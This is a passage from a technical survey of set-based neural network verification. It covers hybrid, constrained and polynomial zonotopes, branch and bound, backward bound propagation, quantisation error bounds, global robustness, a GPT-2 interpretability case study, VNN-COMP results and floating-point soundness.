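Zhang and Xu state that relaxing all the binary factors gives the convex hull for every network, but their proof leaves out the cuts between one union and the next. A layer with one input t in [−1, 1] and neurons z₁ = t and z₂ = t + 0.5 is a counterexample. All its true outputs satisfy h₂ ≥ 1.5h₁. After the first ReLU, the set contains (0, −0.5) and (1, 1.5), so its relaxation also contains (0.25, 0), which lies between them. This point violates the inequality, but the cut at z₂ = 0 keeps it.

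*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) studies hybrid zonotopes whose relaxation is exactly their convex hull. Its example is a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on a two-dimensional test surface. The paper encloses the region where the output exceeds a threshold, as a planner might enclose obstacles on a map. The relaxed set has 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations. For the graph of a network this size, the construction of Ortiz and colleagues needs only 82 continuous factors, 20 binary factors and 60 equations, but its relaxation is looser.

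### The sizes tested so far

Zhang and Xu compared their hybrid zonotopes with their own earlier method, which stores the pieces separately. Both give exact sets:

| System | Time steps | Separate pieces | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity, three-layer controller | 2 | 0.312 s | 0.146 s |
| Four state variables, two-layer controller | 1 | 0.110 s | 0.062 s |

Checking the first system against a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds with mixed-integer programs and 0.063 seconds with linear programs for the separate pieces. The two checks used different commercial solvers, so part of the difference may come from the software. The tests also covered too few steps to show much about how either method scales.

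Ortiz and colleagues apply their representation to function approximation, a controller and handwritten digits. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a hybrid zonotope for the same purpose as Chung and colleagues, because a hybrid zonotope can represent the output set as one object instead of up to 2ⁿ. Lemesle and colleagues include hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT but report that these work only on small networks for now because the mixed-integer programs are so hard to solve.

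The 2026 work on recurrent networks still tests a system of this scale, a model of two connected carts in which one network with four memory units predicts the motion and another with eight controls it. The system has three unstable ReLUs at the second time step and nine at the fifth. Representing all nine exactly gives up to 512 combinations. The relaxed version keeps binary factors only for the two neurons with the largest triangles, which leaves at most four. Adding binary factors never enlarges the set, so a user can tighten it gradually. The paper gives no running times.

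### Branch and bound

A safety proof rarely needs the exact output set. In the running network, the first zonotope already proves g ≤ 5, so cutting it into four pieces is unnecessary. Branch and bound first computes an over-approximation of the output. If this does not decide the property, it splits the problem into two smaller ones and bounds each. It stops when it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample.

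One way to split is to divide the input set. For g ≤ 3, plain zonotopes give these upper bounds on s, with x₂ always in [−1, 1]:

| Range of x₁ | Upper bound on s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 3.5 | split |
| [−1, 0] | 1.83 | proved |
| [0, 1] | 3.17 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 2.3 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | 2.9 | proved |

Three boxes therefore suffice. The choice of input matters, because splitting x₂ at zero instead leaves a bound of 3.17 in both halves.

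The other way is to split on a ReLU, with one subproblem for zᵢ ≥ 0 and one for zᵢ ≤ 0. The neuron then needs no relaxation in either subproblem. For z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero and a constrained zonotope gives s ≤ 2.5. For z₁ ≥ 0, the bound remains 3.5, because at z = (2, 0) the second neuron's triangle relaxation still allows h₂ = 1. Splitting that subproblem on z₂ lowers the bound to 2.5 in both halves. This also takes three subproblems, but it gives the exact maximum.

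Splitting on ReLUs makes an over-approximating method complete, so it eventually decides every property (in exact arithmetic). A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ combinations of signs, and a linear program gives exact bounds for each. If the worst output is unsafe, the program's solution is an actual input that produces it.

This works only if the verifier keeps the conditions zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≤ 0 as constraints. When both neurons of the running network are active, a plain zonotope that keeps the whole diamond gives s = 0.5 + 2ξ₁. Its range is [−1.5, 2.5], although s is never below 0.5.

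Splitting the inputs does not always finish. The property g ≤ 2.5 is true, and the output reaches 2.5 at x = (1, 1). Any square of side δ with a corner at this point contains inputs with z₂ on both sides of zero. For δ < 1, the zonotope's upper bound is 2.5 + δ/2, which stays above 2.5 however small the square is. Proving g ≤ 2.51 takes finitely many boxes, so the problem arises only for properties that hold without any margin.

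Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because a smaller box narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of an image's 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs. The choice of neuron matters, since most splits may barely change the bound. One possible score is the area of a neuron's triangle. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* mentions two alternatives, BaBSR and FSB, which are scoring rules from branch-and-bound verifiers. In the running network, both triangles have area 2, and neither split is enough on its own.

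### Constraints over several neurons

Without splitting, a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot get a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation gives, which is s ≤ 3.5 in the running network. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in the title of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* gives this limit as the reason for representing some neurons exactly.

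A constraint that involves several neurons can pass the limit. To find one, the verifier chooses a linear combination of outputs, such as h₁ + h₂, and computes its maximum over the incoming set with both ReLUs in place. For the diamond the maximum is 2, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is valid. In terms of the factors of the parallelogram relaxation, this is

2ξ₁ + η₁ + η₂ ≤ 2.

Half of the left side is s − 1.5, so this single inequality gives s ≤ 2.5 without the two ReLU splits.

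In larger networks, it is hard to choose which neurons to combine. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The number of sign patterns in a group also doubles with every neuron added, and each group can have many useful inequalities. Verifiers can therefore handle only small groups and some of the constraints.

Even the convex hull of a whole layer's output can be too large for the next layer. If x₁ is fixed at 0 in the running network, then z₁ = x₂ and z₂ = −x₂, so one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero. The possible outputs form two segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle that also contains (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that the following layers compute

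h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂),

which is the smaller of h₁ and h₂. The true result is always 0, but at (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.5. Constraints on h₁ and h₂ cannot exclude this point, because every convex set that contains the two segments contains it as well. The verifier has to split, or add constraints that cover neurons in both layers.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of factors, such as ξ₁ξ₂ or ξ₁², so it can have a curved boundary and need not be convex. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues approximate each neuron by a polynomial and add a new factor for the remaining error.

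For a ReLU with the range [−2, 2], a suitable quadratic enclosure is

h = 0.5z + 0.25z² + 0.125 + 0.125η.

Its error term is a quarter of the parallelogram's 0.5. Applying it to both neurons of the running network gives

s = 0.75 + ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₁² + 0.5ξ₂² + 0.125η₁ + 0.125η₂.

The range of this expression is [0, 3], compared with [−0.5, 3.5] for the plain zonotope. The tighter range proves g ≤ 3 without splits or constraints and shows that the last ReLU is stable.

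Exact bounds are harder to obtain in general, because minimising a polynomial over a cube is difficult. A quick method treats ξ₁² as a separate quantity between 0 and 1. It ignores that ξ₁² is 1 when ξ₁ is −1, so its lower bound on s is −0.5. The number of terms also grows quickly. Squaring an affine form with 784 factors can produce 307,720 quadratic terms, and another quadratic layer raises the degree to four. A verifier then has to merge terms or lower the degree, and both add error.

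## How do these methods compare with other verifiers in tests?

A zonotope verifier propagates a set forward through the network. The main alternative, backward bound propagation, starts from a property to be checked at the output and works back to the inputs. Its best-known versions, DeepPoly and CROWN, sometimes give exactly the same bounds as zonotopes. In published tests, the better method depends on the size of the input set and on whether the analysis requires a single bound or a reusable set.

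### From the output back to the inputs

Suppose that a verifier needs an upper bound on s in the running network. It replaces each quantity with the quantities it depends on, until only the inputs remain:

1. The starting expression is s = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5.
2. Both neurons have the input range [−2, 2], so h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. This gives s ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2.5.
3. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, it follows that s ≤ x₁ + 2.5.
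4. The largest possible x₁ is 1, so s ≤ 3.5.

The x₂ terms cancel in step 3, as the ξ₂ terms did in the zonotope. If an output hᵢ had a negative coefficient in step 2, the verifier would use a lower line for it instead of the upper one.

The lower line can be h ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, whatever the slope of the upper line. In the running example, using the same α for both neurons gives s ≥ 0.5 + 2αx₁, which is at least 0.5 − 2α. Setting α = 0 gives the true minimum, 0.5. Setting α = 0.5 gives −0.5, the same bound as the zonotope, and setting α = 1 gives −1.5.

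The verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw these lines. It computes them layer by layer with the same procedure and passes only these numbers from one layer to the next. The method therefore bounds the outputs in one direction at a time and does not produce an output set. To get a set, the verifier has to combine bounds in several directions into a box or polytope.

DeepPoly sets α to minimise the area between the two lines, so α is 0 if −l is larger than u, and 1 if u is larger. α-CROWN instead searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

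### When the bounds agree and when they differ

Fast-Lin, a backward method with parallel upper and lower lines, matched DeepZ's precision in the tests by Singh and colleagues. When every lower line is parallel to the upper one, backward bounds agree exactly with those from DeepZ's zonotopes. Let w be the coefficient of a hidden output h when the substitution for an upper bound reaches it. The next step gives z the coefficient λw for either sign of w, and adds 2μw to the constant if w is positive and nothing if w is negative. The added constant equals μw + μ|w| in both cases. In the zonotope, h = λz + μ + μη contributes the same λwz and μw, and the term μwη is at most μ|w|. The bounds on hidden neurons agree for the same reason, so by induction the two methods use the same l and u throughout.

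Backward bounds can therefore always match DeepZ for given l and u if the verifier searches over α, because α = λ is one of the choices. A fixed rule for choosing α can give a looser bound. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ in the running network both had a bias of 0.1, giving each the range [−1.9, 2.1]. DeepPoly's rule would choose the slope 1 and give s ≥ −1.3, while the zonotope would give s ≥ −0.445. DeepPoly's bound is again looser even though the region between its lines for each neuron has a slightly smaller area, 3.8 compared with 3.99 for the parallelogram.

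Constrained zonotopes keep both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Multiplying the first by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives h ≥ αz. A slope in the backward method therefore plays the same role as a pair of multipliers in PyRAT's dual bound. By linear programming duality, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles if both methods use the same l and u.

Zhang and Xu repeat an observation by Tran and colleagues that star sets approximate the ReLU much more tightly than DeepZ or DeepPoly does. DeepZ and DeepPoly use fixed slopes, so this comparison does not show that star sets are tighter than α-CROWN, which optimises its slopes.

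### Computation and memory

A zonotope verifier multiplies every generator by each later weight matrix once. A backward verifier makes a new pass for every layer, with one row of coefficients for each neuron, and usually needs separate rows for the lower and upper bounds. The following table gives the number of multiplications in two fully connected networks as a multiple of the number in an ordinary evaluation. The first is the digit network from the earlier example, with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, and the second is the size of an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50.

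| Network | Zonotope, a fifth of ReLUs unstable | Zonotope, all ReLUs unstable | Backward bounds for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, 3,000 ReLUs | about 1,010 | about 1,930 | about 2,730 |
| 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 35 | 155 | about 210 |

On this count, one zonotope pass takes less work than a full set of backward bounds, especially when there are few inputs and few unstable neurons. The backward method creates no generators, so the number of unstable neurons hardly affects how much work it takes.

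The comparison changes when a verifier splits the problem. Each subproblem covers part of the original input set, so the bounds already computed for hidden neurons remain valid. A backward verifier can keep these bounds and repeat only the last substitution, which for one linear question takes about as much work as one ordinary evaluation. A zonotope verifier that propagates each smaller set anew has to process all of that set's generators. Reusing hidden bounds gives looser results for each subproblem, but it lets a verifier bound very many subproblems. This kind of speed helped β-CROWN verify more images than ZonoDual in the tests by Jordan and colleagues.

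A zonotope verifier must keep every generator in memory because later layers use it, whereas a backward verifier can bound a few neurons at a time and then discard their coefficients.

### A network that controls a moving object

Zhang and Xu compared their constrained zonotope method with two others on the model of position and velocity from the earlier timing tests. At each step, a three-layer ReLU network computes a control signal. The position then increases by the velocity plus half the signal, and the velocity increases by the signal. The initial position lies in [2.5, 3] and the initial velocity in [−0.25, 0.25].

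Of the other methods, Reach-LP bounds the controller with CROWN, and Reach-SDP describes the ReLUs by quadratic constraints and solves semidefinite programs, which are harder than linear ones. Zhang and Xu also ran versions that divide the initial set into smaller parts. The error in the table is the excess size of the final enclosure relative to the exact set, after five steps:

| Method | Time | Error |
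|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotope with triangles | 0.320 s | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 s | 330 |
| Reach-LP with a divided input set | 0.891 s | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with a divided input set | 2,048.89 s | 11 |

The triangle method took ten times as long as Reach-LP but reduced the error by a factor of about 400. It was also faster and much tighter than Reach-LP with a divided input set. Zhang and Xu then placed an unsafe region near the system's path. Only the two constrained zonotope methods could prove that the system avoids it.

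The difference probably comes in part from how each method represents the set of states between time steps. A constrained zonotope keeps the factors that link position, velocity and control signal. A method that bounds the new state in a few fixed directions loses some of the set's shape at every step and starts the next step from a larger set. The results in the table come from repeated analysis of one small controller, so a single pass through an image classifier could give a different ranking.

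The second example is a Duffing oscillator, whose motion depends on the cube of its position. Even the method that treats the network exactly cannot give the exact states here, because it must enclose the cubic term. Zhang and Xu linearise the motion around a point and use its second derivatives to bound the remainder, which they add as another constrained zonotope. Over two time steps, the enclosures contained all 1,000 simulated trajectories and tended to be tighter than those from a method based on quadratic programs. Zhang and Xu report no running times for this example.

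### Bounding the error of quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and hidden values as integers with few bits, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the original network. Debbas and colleagues bound this difference for every input in a box. They propagate one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtract the results. The constrained version collects the inequalities from both networks, then solves two linear programs for each output.

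They compared both versions with DRA-Sym, the symbolic mode of an existing verifier called QEBVerif. DRA-Sym tracks the error with linear bounds of the kind that DeepPoly uses. The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits and five input radii, a total of 150 cases. Each cell gives the average width of the error bounds and the average time:

| Input radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | DRA-Sym |
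|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3, 1 ms | 1.4, 94 ms | 8.5, 422 ms |
| 6/256 | 7.7, 1 ms | 4.7, 170 ms | 14.9, 485 ms |
| 13/256 | 175.0, 3 ms | 111.9, 413 ms | 74.0, 611 ms |
| 19/256 | 512.2, 1 ms | 326.5, 541 ms | 194.4, 641 ms |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4, 3 ms | 705.6, 691 ms | 435.0, 660 ms |

The constraints reduced the width by 36–39% at every radius, but the linear programs made the analysis about 190 times slower on average. For small input sets, even the plain zonotope was tighter than DRA-Sym. At radii of 13/256 and above, DRA-Sym was the tightest of the three. The timings also depend on the software, because Debbas and colleagues wrote their program in Julia and compared it with QEBVerif's own implementation.

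The comparison also depends on the number of bits. At a radius of 6/256, the constrained zonotope gave a width of 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for DRA-Sym. At 10 bits, DRA-Sym was slightly better, with a width of 2.8 compared with 3.7.

At a radius of 19/256, the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Quantisation error should shrink as the number of bits grows, so these bounds must consist almost entirely of approximation error. One possible cause is that the two zonotopes have separate input factors, which cannot cancel in the subtraction. Debbas and colleagues tested this by sharing the factors, but the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. The factors that the two activation steps add are a likelier cause, since they still vary independently of each other.

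### Following the difference through the network

DRA-Sym tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer, instead of computing two large sets and subtracting them at the end. This advantage is unrelated to the choice between forward and backward bounds, and zonotopes can also track the difference this way.

Suppose two inputs x and x̃ of the running network both lie in the square and differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Analyzing them separately gives two zonotopes for s, each with its own error terms η₁ and η₂. When we subtract one zonotope from the other, the four error terms alone contribute up to 2, and the bound on the difference in s is ±2.1.

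For a direct analysis, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in the two inputs. The differences in z₁ and z₂ are d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, both within ±0.2. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δ, its output changes by an amount between 0 and Δ, which is ½Δ plus an error of at most ½|Δ|. With new factors κ₁ and κ₂ for the two errors, the difference in s is

d₁ + 0.1κ₁ + 0.1κ₂.

This lies within ±0.3, while the true limit is ±0.2.

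Differential zonotopes use this idea in general. They carry a zonotope for each of the two computations and a third for the difference between them, all with shared factors. Athavale and colleagues describe the rule for linear layers with different weights, which follows from

(W₁x + v₁) − (W₂y + v₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (v₁ − v₂).

If the weights are almost equal, as in a network and its quantised copy, the last two terms are small. If the weights are exactly equal, only W₁(x − y) remains.

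Athavale and colleagues use the second case to prove global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs in the whole input space. An ordinary robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Requiring the network to give both inputs in every pair the same class is often too strict, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. An existing definition therefore requires the class to stay the same only if the network assigns it with high confidence at one of the two inputs. Athavale and colleagues introduce a weaker version that applies only when the confidence is high at both. It suits systems in which a person reviews the low-confidence cases.

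The TwoSafe paper reports that an earlier verifier for global robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles a network with 500 ReLUs, another with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 dimensions. The case studies include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. These networks are small compared with image classifiers, but global robustness is a much stronger property than robustness around a single image.

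### Parts of language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies zonotopes to components of language models. Researchers often interpret a language model through a replacement network whose hidden neurons, called features, are mostly inactive and have readable labels. One kind, a sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the model's internal state at one layer. Another, a transcoder, reproduces the output of one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network inside each block of the model. An interpretation is reliable only if the replacement behaves like the original, including when someone rephrases the input.

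Ladner and Althoff treat the difference between the original component and its replacement as a network. They take the internal states that paraphrases of a sentence produce, enclose them in a box, and use CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, to bound the difference over the whole box. Their main tests use GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters.

Its replacement networks have 24,576 hidden neurons, while the internal state has 768 entries. A plain zonotope in the hidden layer could need 25,344 generators, or about 623 million matrix entries, which take up 5 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The verifier can avoid building this zonotope when the inputs form a box, because interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of every hidden neuron, and these ranges determine all the slopes in advance. It can then multiply the decoder weights, the slopes and the encoder weights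 into a single 768 × 768 matrix and keep the approximation error as an interval for each output. Backward substitution with parallel lines computes the same product, so the two approaches are nearly the same here.

The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the proven bound on the reconstruction error was below 1 in every coordinate. Paraphrasing changed the model's internal state by similar amounts. The bounds became much larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose zonotopes cannot fully explain the increase.

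Set-based training of the layer-6 autoencoder reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 for every input in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

These results are for single components. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that the output box of each block lies inside the input box of the next. The boxes in their tests are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

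### What the competition measures

VNN-COMP compares complete tools on the same problems every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. The organisers run all tools on the same type of cloud computer, with parameters that the tool authors supply. All networks and properties come in standard file formats.

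α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and they had to choose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. The main tools use different representations:

| Tool | Main representation |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | backward linear bounds |
| MN-BaB | DeepPoly bounds with constraints over several neurons |
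| PyRAT | boxes combined with zonotopes, constrained zonotopes or DeepPoly bounds |
| NNV and nnenum | star sets with linear programs |
| CORA | zonotopes |

PyRAT was third in 2023 and second in 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues, so a tool built around sets can compete with backward methods. But a ranking does not isolate the effect of the set representation. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both use branch and bound, and PyRAT tries random inputs and adversarial attacks before it starts its analysis. A tool can gain points from a better splitting rule, a faster implementation or a stronger attack. The tests by Zhang and Xu and by Debbas and colleagues are smaller, but they give more information about the sets themselves.

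Network size is also hard to compare between studies. The 2026 quantisation study by Debbas and colleagues uses networks with 300 hidden neurons, far fewer than the 88,500 in DeepZ's largest test. But DeepZ verified a specially trained network against small changes to single images, whereas the quantisation study has to follow two networks at once, over input boxes that extend up to 0.1 in each direction.

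A separate competition covers networks that control physical systems, because the verifier must follow the system over many time steps. The 2026 competition had 12 benchmarks and four participating tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

### Whether a proof survives rounding

Tools handle rounding differently. DeepZ keeps its results valid by using a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient, since a factor whose coefficient lies in [a, b] can contribute at most the larger of |a| and |b|.

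PyRAT, by Lemesle and colleagues, supports outward rounding only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. Users with large networks may therefore have to choose between a fast analysis on a GPU and a fully sound one.

Standard error analysis gives an upper bound on the rounding error in a sum of 784 products of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the sum of their absolute values in double precision, and about 5 × 10⁻⁵ times that sum in single precision, which graphics processors often use. Later layers can magnify these errors. They may invalidate a proof whose bound only just satisfies the property, though usually not one with a comfortable margin.

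Linear programs add another source of error because solvers accept small constraint violations and stop close to the optimum. When a verifier minimises s, the violations are harmless because they can only lower the result, but stopping too early is again a danger.

The emptiness test of Zhang and Xu is similarly sensitive. Suppose values of s between −0.5 and 0.5 are unsafe in the running network. The value 0.5 is reachable, and the exact result of the test is t = 1, which means the sets touch. If the solver returned 1.00000001, the verifier would wrongly conclude the system is safe. Requiring t to exceed 1 by a clear margin reduces this risk.

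Debbas and colleagues give each linear program two seconds and use the plain zonotope bound if the solver does not finish. This handles timeouts safely, but results from solves that do finish can still contain rounding errors. PyRAT's dual formula is valid for any nonnegative multipliers, so a tool could account for these errors by taking the multipliers from any fast solver, setting negative ones to zero, and evaluating the formula with outward rounding.

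Machine-checked proofs can catch a wrong formula, such as the misprinted half-space in Zhang and Xu's description of the triangle, but they do not by themselves account for rounding in the program that applies the formula. Athavale and colleagues formalised their core results in the proof assistant Isabelle, and Ladner and Althoff checked the additional steps of their method in Lean.

The deployed network also rounds. In exact arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ equals 1. In single precision, a program that works from left to right gets 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, while one that computes 10⁸ − 10⁸ first gets 1. A verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic could therefore prove that a neuron always outputs 1, and the deployed software could still output 0. To cover this case, a verifier must model the hardware and the order of its operations. Counterexamples are easier to confirm, because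 the user can run the deployed network on the input.
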